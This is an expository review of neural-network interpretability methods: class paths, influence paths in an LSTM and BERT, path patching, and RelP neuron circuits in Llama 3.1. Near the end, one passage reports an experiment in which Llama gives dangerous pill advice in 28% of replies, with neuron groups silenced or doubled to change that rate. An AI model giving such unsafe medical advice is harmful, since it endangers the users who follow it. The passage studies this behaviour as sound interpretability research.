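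To judge whether 0.5 is high or low, we need to know what similarity to expect by chance. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, derived this for ecologists who study which species live in the same places. Suppose each path includes any given synapse independently with probability q. The synapse is in both paths with probability q² and in at least one with probability 2q − q², so the expected similarity is

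q² / (2q − q²) = q / (2 − q)

If the paths have different densities p₁ and p₂, the formula becomes p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂).

A class path in LeNet cannot be larger than the union of all class paths, so q is at most 0.138 and the similarity expected by chance is at most 0.07. A similarity of 0.5 is far above this level, which shows that the paths of different classes overlap heavily.

But many of the other synapses may be useless for every digit, so it could be fairer to count only the 13.8% that at least one image used. If each class used a random two thirds of this pool, the expected similarity would be 0.5, the same as the observed average. Ten random sets of that size would also cover 99.998% of the pool, so the union is consistent with random selection as well. Against this second reference, the classes overlap about as much as chance predicts. If different classes used separate parts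 of the network, their similarity would be below chance, but the average of 0.5 isn't below chance against either reference.

The variation in similarity across pairs of classes is better evidence that the paths carry information about class. If every class selected synapses at random with the same density, all pairs would be about equally similar, but their similarities range from 0.35 to 0.6.

A proper reference for chance similarity should also match the density of each layer. In LeNet, the first convolutional layer has a much denser path than later layers. Suppose a network has two equally large layers, and each path includes a random 90% of the first and 10% of the second. The overall density is 50%, for which the formula gives a similarity of 0.33, but the chance similarity is 0.69 because the paths overlap heavily in the first layer.

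Qiu and colleagues also merged the ImageNet class paths in ResNet-50 one after another. The union grew quickly over the first 50 classes and more slowly afterwards. They connect this to ImageNet's hierarchy, which has about 100 basic categories. But random sets produce a similar curve. The union of k random sets with density q covers 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ of the units, so at 10% density, five sets cover 41% and 50 sets cover 99.5%. Merging related classes first and comparing the curve with one for a shuffled order would better test whether the hierarchy explains the slowdown.

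Gan and colleagues call class paths "distinctive" because their average similarity was 36.2% in AlexNet, for ten random ImageNet classes, and 61.2% in ResNet-18, for the classes of CIFAR-10. At these averages, two classes with paths of equal size share 53% of their paths in AlexNet and 76% in ResNet-18. The most similar pair in the AlexNet sample reached only 38.2%, barely above the average. This narrow range resembles what random selection from a common pool would produce, although the highest similarity among all 1,000 classes was 44%.

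The best evidence for specialization comes from changes during training. When Qiu and colleagues traced a ResNet at several stages, the class paths first became more similar while their density stayed the same. Next, the density fell and different classes began to use different weights. This divergence may only reflect the lower density, which also reduces the similarity expected by chance. But in the last phase, the similarity of the weights continued to fall even though their density rose slightly, which by chance alone would have made them more similar.

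### Comparing images within a class

As another reference, Xie and colleagues compared the traces of single images from the same class in pairs, layer by layer, and averaged the similarities. The table adds the chance level, calculated from the average share of neurons in a trace. The true chance level is somewhat higher if this share varies between layers.

| Network and data | Neurons in trace | Chance | Different classes | Same class | Same cluster | Same class, different clusters |
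| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five-layer network, handwritten digits | 12.8% | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| 12-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 20.9% | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 17.9% | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| AlexNet, house numbers | 23.0% | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| VGG16, ten ImageNet classes | 41.1% | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.33 |

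In all five networks, the traces of images from different classes overlap more than chance predicts, and those of images from the same class overlap even more. This supports a weaker form of specialization, in which each class uses some neurons more than other classes do, but classes also share many neurons.

In the last column, two clusters of one class overlap about as little as two different classes, so a class may contain several kinds of decision. For example, Xie and colleagues suggest that the network may treat black dogs and white dogs differently.

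Clustering exaggerates this result because it puts dissimilar traces into different groups. The averages are also hard to reconcile. For the ImageNet classes, similarity is slightly higher within a class (0.549) than within a cluster (0.546), although an average over all pairs in a class should lie between the last two columns. This may be because small clusters count as much as large ones, in which case the last column may mostly describe a few unusual images.

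### Later layers depend more on class

Similarities averaged over a whole network do not show where the classes begin to separate. Yu, Qin and Chen (2018), in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how much each VGG16 filter's mean activation varied between the CIFAR-10 classes. The variation increased with depth. Early filters usually detect edges and colours, which are useful for every class, while many late filters responded mainly to one class.

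They use this trend to turn the ten-class network into single-class detectors, a method they call critical path distillation. For a given class, they score each filter by multiplying its mean absolute activation by the size of its gradient with respect to the class's logit. They keep all filters in the early layers but only the top 10% in each of the last six convolutional layers, or 52 out of 512. They set the output layer's biases to 0 and do not retrain the network. Removing the other filters reduces the model from 59.0 to 11.4 megabytes.

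On average, the detectors accepted 98.6% of the pictures of their own class and 11.0% of the pictures from other classes. There are nine other classes of the same size, so about half of the accepted pictures belonged to the wrong class. The selected filters are enough to recognise the class, but the network probably needs some of the removed ones to rule out other classes.

Yu and colleagues describe the paths of different classes as "almost exclusive". But two random selections of 52 filters out of 512 would share only about five, a Jaccard similarity of 0.05, so a small overlap between paths this narrow would not be evidence of specialization.

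Wang and colleagues, who introduced the gates, found a similar trend by clustering. For each of the 13 convolutional layers in VGG-16, they grouped 50,000 ImageNet pictures by their gates and compared the clusters with the true classes. They used three scores:

- Homogeneity is 1 if every cluster contains only one class.
- Completeness is 1 if all pictures of a class are in the same cluster.
- V-measure is the harmonic mean of the two.

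All three scores rose with depth for both clustering algorithms. The rise is more informative than the scores themselves, which can be high by chance. If we divide the 50,000 pictures randomly into 1,000 clusters of 50, all three scores are about 0.44, because each cluster can contain at most 50 of the 1,000 classes. The method also fits the gates to reproduce the network's class probabilities, so we should expect late gates to depend on the class to some extent.

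### Paths as sequences of clusters

*PathFinder* (İrsoy and Alpaydın, 2022) uses k-means to cluster the training images at each layer by the activations of the whole layer, without selecting any neurons. An image's path is the sequence of clusters it belongs to from layer to layer. A Sankey diagram shows the paths, with wider bands representing more images.

In a digit classifier, the second layer was divided into 30 clusters and the third into 15. Four paths covered 97.3% of the zeros. They started in different second-layer clusters, which corresponded to different ways of writing a 0, and met in a single third-layer cluster. Most digits had two or three main paths, partly because 30 clusters leave an average of three per digit. The thin bands in the diagram show unusual images, such as a few zeros that passed through a cluster consisting almost entirely of sixes.

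The method clusters activations instead of contributions, so its paths can separate images by properties that do not affect the decision. In a network that labels photographs of faces, the "rosy cheeks" label had two main clusters in the last hidden layer, which differed in hair colour.

İrsoy and Alpaydın also applied the method to a recurrent network that reads the movements of a pen one step at a time. Here a path runs through time steps instead of layers. The digits 2, 3 and 7 started in the same cluster because they share a similar stroke at the top right. The sevens left this cluster once the stroke had gone far enough down to rule out a 2 or a 3. The twos and threes moved to another cluster together, and the threes left it when the pen had drawn enough to rule out a 2.

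## Following influence along single routes through a network

The chain rule splits a gradient into one term per influence path, or route, which gives each chain of neurons its own share of the output. An effective path contains many chains and does not separate their shares. Separating them reveals opposing effects that cancel out in a neuron's score. However, the number of routes quickly becomes unmanageable, and a route's influence may differ from the effect of cutting it.

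### Splitting a gradient into routes

The influence of a route is the product of the gradients along its connections. The gradient of the output y with respect to the input x is the sum of these products over all routes p:

∂y/∂x = Σₚ Π ∂nₖ/∂nⱼ

The product multiplies the gradients of every connection from a node nⱼ to the next node nₖ on the route. In the example network at x = 1, the route x–a–s–y has gradients of 2, 1 and 1, so its influence is 2. The last gradient on x–a–t–y is −1, so that route's influence is −2. The table also gives each route's average influence over inputs from 0 to 1.

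| Route | Influence at x = 1 | Average from x = 0 to x = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x–a–s–y | 2 | 2 |
| x–a–t–y | −2 | −1 |
| x–b–s–y | 2 | 2 |
| x–b–t–y | −2 | −1 |
| x–c–u–y | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 1 | 3 |

The first sum is the slope of y at x = 1. The averages add up to 3, the full change in y, because the input changes by 1. Routes through t average −1 because t is inactive for the first half of the integration path.

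Neuron a's two averages, 2 and −1, add up to its conductance of 1. At x = 1 its routes cancel, so gradient times activation gives it a score of 0, the same score a neuron with no influence would get.

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in language models. A component can affect the output directly and indirectly, through later layers. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating one can make the component's score far too low. The paper's remedy, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. Blocking only t in the example would likewise restore a's gradient to 1. Of three components that were among the worst misses GradDrop corrected, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects. The third had no direct effect,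 so any cancellation there must have been between indirect routes.

### Too many routes to list

If every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, the number of routes is the product of the layer widths. Ten layers of 100 neurons give each input 10²⁰ routes. Skip connections, which carry a block's input past it unchanged, double the number of routes with every block.

Most of these routes may matter very little. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) studied an image classifier with 110 layers in 54 blocks. A route can go through or skip each block, so there are 2⁵⁴ routes. Over 95% of them go through 19 to 35 blocks. But the gradient along a route shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it went through, so most of the total gradient came from routes through only about 5 to 17 blocks (10 to 34 layers).

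Ordinary backpropagation avoids listing routes by adding up the gradients along all onward routes at each node. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, replaced this sum with a maximum to find the strongest route in time proportional to the number of connections. If some gradients are negative, the program has to keep both the largest and the smallest product at each node, because multiplying by a negative number reverses their order. Using absolute values removes the need to keep both, but ignores the direction of the effect.

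The shortcut works for one input at a time. It can't find the route with the highest average influence over an integration path, because the best continuation from a node may change as the input moves along the path. A greedy search is a practical substitute. At each layer, it picks the node whose routes have the most influence in total, then considers only routes through that node.

Cancellation can make a greedy search miss the strongest route. If the input to the example is 1.1 instead of 1, a's two routes contribute 2.2 and −1.2, for a total of 1, while c's only route contributes 1.1. The search picks c and returns x–c–u–y, although x–a–s–y is twice as strong. Even an exact search for the strongest route can miss most of the influence when that influence is spread over thousands of weak routes.

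### Subject-verb agreement in an LSTM

Lu and colleagues used influence paths to study how a language model matches a verb to its subject, as in "the boys behind the tree run". Their model was a two-layer LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and stores information in a memory called the cell state. Gates control how much of this memory the network keeps, how much new content it writes and how much it passes on. The new content comes from a "candidate state".

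The target was the score of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one. For the baseline, Lu and colleagues replaced the subject's embedding, the list of numbers representing the word, with the midpoint between the embeddings of the word's singular and plural forms. The integration path therefore changes only the subject's grammatical number. The influences of all routes, weighted by this change, add up to the resulting change in the target.

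Treating each gate or state as one node kept the number of routes manageable. There were 16 routes when the verb directly followed the subject, 6,946 when a prepositional phrase came between them, and 41,561 when there was an adverb as well.

The same route had the most positive influence in all three sentence types. It runs through the candidate and cell states of the first layer into the candidate state of the second, then enters the second layer's cell state and stays there until the verb. This primary path accounted for 47% of the positive influence for singular subjects directly before the verb, 10% with a prepositional phrase and 7% with the adverb. For plural subjects, the figures were 33%, 5% and 3%. Even 3% is over a thousand times what each of the 41,561 routes would have if influence were divided equally. However, the primary path beat a randomly chosen route in only 91% to 93%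 of comparisons for plural subjects, so it can't have been the strongest route in every sentence.

Lu and colleagues then split the cell-state part of the primary path into its 650 neurons. Neurons 125 and 337 in the second layer consistently had the most influence. Lakretz and colleagues had found the same two by ablation, but assigned one to singular subjects and the other to plural ones, and considered both specific to long distances between subject and verb. In the path analysis, both neurons mattered for singular and plural subjects alike, even when no words separated subject and verb. Lu and colleagues suggest that the ablation results differed because setting a gate to 0 may not be neutral between singular and plural.

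A noun between the subject and verb, called an attractor, can interfere with agreement if its number differs from the subject's. The attractor's influence followed the equivalent primary path but usually favoured the wrong verb form. This influence was negative in 77% of sentences with a singular subject and a plural attractor, and in 94% of those with a plural subject and a singular attractor. The primary path from the subject carried the same share of the positive influence with or without an attractor. The model therefore seems to make mistakes when the attractor's influence outweighs the subject's, and not because information about the subject's number is lost.

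To test these conclusions, Lu and colleagues fixed selected gates and candidate states at their average values and measured how often the model still preferred the correct verb form. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Left active | Prepositional phrase | Phrase and adverb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole model | 87% | 96% |
| Only the subject's primary path | 70% | 69% |
| Only the other noun's primary path | 48% | 50% |
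| All except the subject's primary path | 51% | 55% |
| All except the other noun's primary path | 93% | 99% |

Blocking the subject's primary path reduced accuracy almost to guessing, so the model needs the nodes on that path. Blocking the path of a plural attractor after a singular subject raised accuracy from 74% to 94% in the sentences without an adverb. But the subject's path alone preserved only about half of the model's advantage over guessing, which doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that the other paths are insignificant. The test also doesn't isolate a single path, because fixing a node blocks every path through it.

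### Influence patterns in BERT

BERT is a transformer that reads all the words of a sentence together and can predict a missing one. At each layer, it has an embedding for every word position. Attention heads move information between positions, and skip connections carry each embedding forward at the same position. A sentence of about ten words has at least a million routes through the embeddings, or 100 billion if heads and skip connections count as separate nodes.

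*Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) therefore groups routes into patterns. A pattern is an ordered list of nodes and includes every route that passes through them in that order. Its influence is the product of the gradients between successive listed nodes, averaged along the integration path. In the example network, the pattern x–a–y includes two routes and has an influence of 1. Adding s to the pattern leaves one route, with an influence of 2.

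Their greedy search refines a pattern in three steps:

1. Start with only the input word and the target, a pattern that includes every route between them.
2. At each layer, add the word position whose embedding gives the pattern the most influence.
3. Between successive embeddings, add the attention head or skip connection with the most influence.

If a word counts against the correct answer, the search looks for the most negative pattern instead. Lu and colleagues compared the pattern found for each of 100 words with 1,000 random ones, and on average it was stronger than 999.96 of them. Each word has roughly 100,000 embedding routes, so at that rate about four would still be stronger than the one found.

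In six grammar tests, the patterns held 22% to 33% of the positive influence at the level of embeddings. After the third step, they held 14% to 21%, though they included fewer than two in every million routes. In a sentiment test with a larger BERT, the figures were only 7% and 1%, possibly because sentiment depends on more varied information. Each percentage compares a pattern with a word's net influence after cancellation, so percentages for different patterns can add up to more than 100%. In the example, x–a–s–y and x–b–s–y would each hold 67%, or 133% together.

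The patterns used skip connections about three times as often as attention heads. In the sentences that Lu and colleagues plotted, the subject's number stayed at the subject's position until the last layer, where an attention head moved it to the blank. Only attention can move information between positions, so the result shows when the move happens rather than whether attention matters. The search also compares a skip connection with one head at a time, although a layer's heads could have more influence together. But replacing the skip connections in the patterns with all the corresponding heads left accuracy close to chance, so the heads could not substitute for them.

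For the main test, Lu and colleagues kept the embeddings in the patterns of positively influential words and set the others to zero. They compared this with other ways of choosing the same number of embeddings. The table shows the average accuracy over the seven tests.

| Embeddings kept | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| All (original model) | 92% |
| Influence patterns | 98% |
| Highest conductance | 89% |
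| Highest internal influence | 59% |
| Largest attention weights | 57% |
| Random | 55% |

Attention weights measure how strongly each position draws on the others, and researchers often use them to trace information. Here they did hardly better than random selection. They are never negative, so they cannot distinguish a word that supports the correct answer from one that opposes it. Still, in the grammar tests, the search chose the head with the largest attention weight in 46% to 59% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance.

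The reduced model probably beat the full one because the grammar target already includes the correct answer. Keeping only patterns that favour this answer removes interference that remains in the full model. Most of the gain over attention weights can also be achieved without following routes, since choosing embeddings by conductance gave 89%.

Individual patterns suggested that BERT sometimes gets the right answer for the wrong reason. In sentences such as "the author that the guards like is young", the influence of "that" followed the same route as the influence of the singular subject, as if BERT treated "that" as a singular pronoun. It took a different route when the subject was plural. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that such examples need more quantitative analysis.

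Du and colleagues later analysed the same six-layer BERT with their exact search for the strongest route, using gradients at the actual input. They also found that the subject's influence passed mostly through skip connections before entering attention in the last layer. There, 76% of it went through the keys, which help determine how much attention a word receives, rather than the values, which carry the content. This agreement makes it less likely that the main result is an artefact of the greedy search, though both methods depend on gradients.

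### Is a route's influence causal?

In the LSTM paper, Lu and colleagues call influence paths "a causal account". That description is reasonable for the total influence, which equals the change in the target when the subject's embedding moves from the neutral midpoint to its real value. It is less justified for individual routes, because gradients describe small changes and averaging them does not show what happens if we cut one route.

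To cut x–a–t–y in the example, we can pass t the value that a has at x = 0 while still passing s a's normal value. This turns t off and raises y from 3 to 5, so the route's effect is −2, twice its average influence of −1. Cutting x–b–t–y as well leaves y at 5. The average influences split the joint effect of −2 equally between the two routes, much as conductance splits the credit between a and b.

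Lu and colleagues also describe ablation as "association-based", although it is an intervention. Their tests with fixed gates are better evidence of causation than the gradients are.

Even for a single connection, a gradient estimate can differ greatly from the effect of a real intervention. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the two for connections in a language model. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects (R² = 0.27) and were typically about twice as large.

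### Intervening on routes directly

Path patching measures the effects of routes without gradients. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) rewrite the network so that every route has its own copy of the input. They give the original input to the routes they consider important and a different input to the others. If the selected routes fully explain the behaviour, the output stays the same. The effect measured this way corresponds to what the causality researcher Judea Pearl calls a path-specific effect.

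Induction heads help a language model continue a sequence it has already seen. After "Nathan" has appeared once, for example, they help the model complete a later "N" with "athan". In a test of a standard explanation of these heads in a two-layer model, the routes in its simplest version accounted for 28% of the heads' effect on the prediction error. Adding routes through other first-layer heads raised this to 49%, so a plausible account of a few routes can miss more than half of the effect.

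Interventions can also separate skip connections from the layers they bypass. *Beyond Importance* (2026) changed an early signal in a language model while holding the late layers at their original values. This restored part of the original output, which would not have happened if those layers only passed the signal on. The late feedforward layers accounted for about three times as much of the effect as late attention. The result shows that an available skip connection need not carry most of the effect. It concerns factual recall, so it doesn't contradict the findings on grammar in BERT.

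Searching for whole routes by intervention remains difficult in larger models. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues) introduced Isolating Path Effects, which removes a single route's effect or replaces it with the effect from another input. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) compared it with other methods on the task of choosing between two names. On a measure of distance from the full model's behaviour, where 0 is perfect, it scored 0.02 in GPT-2, level with the best methods. In Qwen-2.5 it scored 0.57, compared with 0.01 for the best method and 0.72 for random selection. Part of the reason may be that Qwen-2.5 has twice as many layers as GPT-2, and therefore many more routes.

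Some recent methods rank nodes by the combined strength of all their routes to the target instead of listing individual routes. *DifFRACT* (2026) does this for image generators and keeps the nodes that account for 80% of the total. Before ranking, it merges the nodes that represent the same feature at different image positions. This makes the graph about ten times smaller but can hide opposite effects at different positions.

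## Finding the neurons behind a language model's answer

Ranking nodes by total effect, without listing routes, lets researchers trace an answer to single neurons in models with billions of parameters. For several years, researchers rarely tried this with language models because they expected the neurons to be too numerous and ambiguous to explain anything. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons can account for nearly all of a model's preference for a singular or plural verb. Their result depends on which numbers inside the model count as neurons and how they are scored.

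### The parts of a transformer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each one. Researchers call this list the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream at every position and adds two results to it:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

An attention head moves information between positions by assigning weights to the tokens it can see and adding up information from them in proportion to those weights. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward block) works on one position at a time. It expands the stream into thousands of numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and then shrinks the result to the stream's original length with a matrix called the down projection. In this section, a neuron is one of those thousands of numbers, taken just before the down projection.

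Many recent models have gated MLPs, in which each neuron is a product:

h = SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) = g · σ(g)

Both g and u are weighted sums of the stream, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or about 459,000 at each position. A neuron counts as a separate node at each position because its effect may differ between positions.

### Why researchers turned to learned features

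One neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is probably because models have to represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons. This spreading is called superposition. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) adds that interpretable features are typically combinations of very many neurons, so a circuit of neurons could be too large to understand.

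Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, whose features often correspond to recognisable concepts. A transcoder is a similar network, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can replace the MLP's computation as well as describe its activations.

In early comparisons, learned features accounted for a model's behaviour more compactly than neurons did. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) studied verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. About 100 autoencoder features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

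### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues use learned features to build attribution graphs, which show the intermediate steps leading to one answer. They train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and help to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When they replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with this transcoder, its next-token prediction matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts.

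To match the original model exactly on a given prompt, they add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalisation (a step that rescales the stream) at their values for that prompt. The input to each feature t is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and the contribution of node s is

A(s→t) = aₛ · w(s→t)

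Here aₛ is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is the total weight of all the linear routes from s to t. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by a fifth.

In one example, the model had to complete the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph contained three main paths, which started at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path led first to features that promote the word's first letter, then to features that promote "DAG".

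The error nodes force the outputs to match, so a matching output is not evidence that the graph shows the original model's mechanism. To test the graphs, Ameisen and colleagues changed feature activations in the original model, and the effects were mostly consistent with the graphs.

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing stops when it reaches one, even though they can matter a great deal. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely damaged Pythia-70M's performance, while removing those for MLPs and attention did less damage.

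Freezing attention leaves another gap, because the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why the heads moved it. "National" had little influence in the acronym graph, perhaps because it mainly affects the attention weights. The gap could be large in other tasks too, since in BERT the subject's influence entered the last layer's attention mostly through the keys, which help set those weights.

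Attribution graphs have proved useful despite these gaps. Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring model features, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* (2026), a classifier predicted reasoning errors from the structure of these graphs, and interventions on individual transcoder features corrected some errors. The structures that predicted errors differed between types of reasoning task.

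### Scoring neurons with RelP

Ameisen and colleagues note that the same graphs can use MLP neurons instead of learned features. This removes the need for error nodes, since the neurons are part of the model itself. But each neuron's contribution still has to be scored accurately, and plain gradients can be very inaccurate. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues estimated the effects of patching MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the gradient estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the real effects, while estimates from relevance patching (RelP) had a correlation of 0.956.

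RelP leaves the model's outputs unchanged and alters only the backward pass. It treats parts of each nonlinear operation as constants:

| Operation | Formula | Treatment in the backward pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normalisation | stream ÷ its overall size | Size is constant |
| SiLU | g · σ(g) | σ(g) is constant |
| Attention | sum of weight × value | Weights are constant |
| Gated product | SiLU(g) · u | Gradient is halved |

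The SiLU rule can correct the sign of a contribution. At g = −2, for example, the function's value is −0.24 and its slope is −0.09. Multiplying the slope by the input gives +0.18, which has the wrong sign. The rule instead holds σ(g) fixed at 0.12 and gives 0.12 × (−2) = −0.24, which equals the function's value.

The half rule prevents double counting. If a neuron's value is the product of 2 and 3, multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 6 twice, for a total of 12. Halving the gradients gives 3 and 3, which add up to the neuron's value. Arora and colleagues prove that, with this rule, RelP has completeness for Llama's architecture without any integration.

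The proof assumes that the network has no biases. In the example network, where neuron t has a bias, RelP gives a and b scores of 0, just as gradient times activation does. So RelP doesn't recover credit lost through saturation, though it does improve on gradients for smooth functions and products.

### From scores to a circuit

Arora and colleagues tested neurons on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Their procedure has five steps:

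1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in the subject's number, such as "The parents" and "The parent".
2. Take as the target the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one.
3. Multiply the difference in each neuron's activation between the two prompts by its RelP gradient, and average the result over 300 pairs.
4. Keep the highest-scoring neurons, set the others to their mean activations, and measure how much of the target remains on 40 new pairs.
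5. Score the connections between the selected neurons.

The score in step 3 is

score(v) = [v(x) − v(x′)] · ∂m/∂v

where x and x′ are the two prompts, m is the target, and the gradient comes from the altered backward pass. Without a second prompt, v(x′) becomes 0.

A connection's score measures how much of the target flows from neuron s through neuron t:

flow(s→t) = [s · (∂t/∂s) / t] · score(t)

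The fraction in brackets is the share of t's activation that comes from s. In the example network, with 0 as the reference, a supplies half of s's activation of 4. Since s has a score of 4, the flow from a to s is 2. The flow from a to t is −2, so the two flows cancel in a's score, as a's two routes did.

In Llama, gradients can also pass from one neuron to another through the MLPs in between. Blocking these routes, so that each connection measures only a direct effect, gave better circuits. A circuit built from the top 1,000 neurons preserved over 80% of the target with about 100,000 connections, which is still far too many for a person to read.

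### Are neurons as sparse as learned features?

With RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced the agreement behaviour almost perfectly, and about 100 were enough to control it. Circuits of autoencoder features had to be about as large.

Most of the improvement over earlier results comes from the definition of a neuron. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons used the numbers after the down projection, while their own work used the numbers before it. This change alone made circuits about 100 times smaller. Before the projection, the nonlinear function acts on each number separately, which encourages the model to give individual numbers distinct roles. The projection then mixes all the neurons together, so individual numbers in its output have no special meaning.

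With integrated gradients as the scoring method, circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of autoencoder features. Scoring with RelP instead closed this gap. But RelP's advantage may be limited to small units. On a benchmark that scores whole attention heads and MLPs in Llama 3.1, RelP and an ordinary gradient method had the same average error, 0.08.

Other choices mattered less. Neurons before the projection still did best when Arora and colleagues scored them without paired prompts, or replaced removed neurons with zero instead of the mean. Results were similar in two Gemma 2 models, where larger autoencoders helped little.

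The 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism. The circuit's nodes are all MLP neurons, so the attention heads keep working normally when the other neurons are ablated. The target also covers only the choice between two forms of one verb, and the model may need many more neurons to decide which verb fits. However, the comparison slightly favours autoencoders, because it counts an error node as a single node even though it can hold everything the features missed.

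A small circuit can still be hard to interpret. One of the highest-scoring neurons at the subject's position has negative activations on plural subjects in English, but its positive activations seem to mark plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese. Another has an automatically generated label about production processes in the chemical industry. Few neurons matter for this task, but each may have several meanings.

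### From Dallas to Austin

To answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a model has to identify Texas and then recall its capital. Researchers had already used attribution graphs to find both steps in other models. Arora and colleagues looked for them in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 such questions.

This time the target was the sum of the five highest logits, and the circuit included every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of that sum, except for 12 that were active on every task. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question, of which 23 with meaningful descriptions were selected and formed six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

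They then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name capitals of other states. Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer. Changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group had a surprisingly large effect, making the model answer with the state instead of the capital for most of the 50 questions.

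These interventions are good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step. They don't show that 23 neurons are enough to produce the answer, because the other 234 stayed active. Choosing neurons by their descriptions also made it more likely that the groups would fit the expected explanation.

### Describing groups of neurons automatically

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) replace the manual selection with an automatic procedure. They argue that the text immediately before a neuron's position is often not enough to describe what the neuron does. In Llama, the preceding eight tokens explained activations well only in the first three layers.

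ADAG therefore gives each neuron two profiles. One lists how much each input token contributes to the neuron's activation, and the other lists how much the neuron contributes to each possible answer. If p is the cosine similarity of two neurons' input profiles and q is that of their output profiles, with negative values set to 0, their overall similarity is

2pq / (p + q)

In the example network, neurons s and t both respond to x but push y in opposite directions, so q and their overall similarity are both 0. Neurons s and u push y in the same direction and have a similarity of 1. An algorithm uses these similarities to sort the neurons into groups, but the researchers choose how many.

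Language models then write descriptions of each group and test them by predicting the group's profiles from the description alone. For eight groups in the Dallas circuit, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.77 with the real input profiles, compared with 0.78 for descriptions by a human expert. For output profiles, the average was 0.81 for the language model's descriptions and 0.65 for the expert's. The comparison is biased towards the language model because the procedure kept the best of its 20 descriptions for each group.

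On the Dallas question, the model normally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the "Dallas Texas" group to 0 lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Setting a group that promotes capital cities to 0 made "Texas" the top answer. Most groups had little effect on their own.

Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to give dangerous advice about taking pills. They measured how each group's contribution correlated with the rate of harmful replies across about 150 versions of the prompt. They then silenced or doubled the group on the original prompt, which normally produced harmful advice in 28% of replies.

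| Group's description | Correlation with harmful advice | Harmful replies, group silenced | Harmful replies, group doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 0.24 | 56% | 38% |

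The first two groups behaved as their correlations suggest. The second responds to the word "ridiculous", which the user in the prompt uses to describe the model's earlier advice. Silencing the other three had the opposite effect of what their correlations predict. For example, silencing "medication safety deflection" should have made harmful advice more common, but instead eliminated it. A plausible description and a clear correlation are therefore not enough to establish what a group does.

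A simpler approach is to have a language model sort individual features into groups based on their descriptions. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) tried this on transcoder features in Gemma 2 2B. The method found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. It cost about five cents per graph, while manual annotation can take one to two hours.

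Patel and colleagues then repeated the test with raw neurons. The method placed 21.6% of neurons in a named group, compared with 60.2% of transcoder features. For a question about Burlington, it found a "Vermont" group among the features but not among the neurons. The difference in percentages is partly due to the size of the graphs. They contained about 148 neurons or 45 features on average, and the method placed similar numbers of each in named groups (32 neurons and 27 features). Still, this is some of the best evidence for learned features, because it suggests that important neurons are less likely than important features to have a clear meaning of their own.

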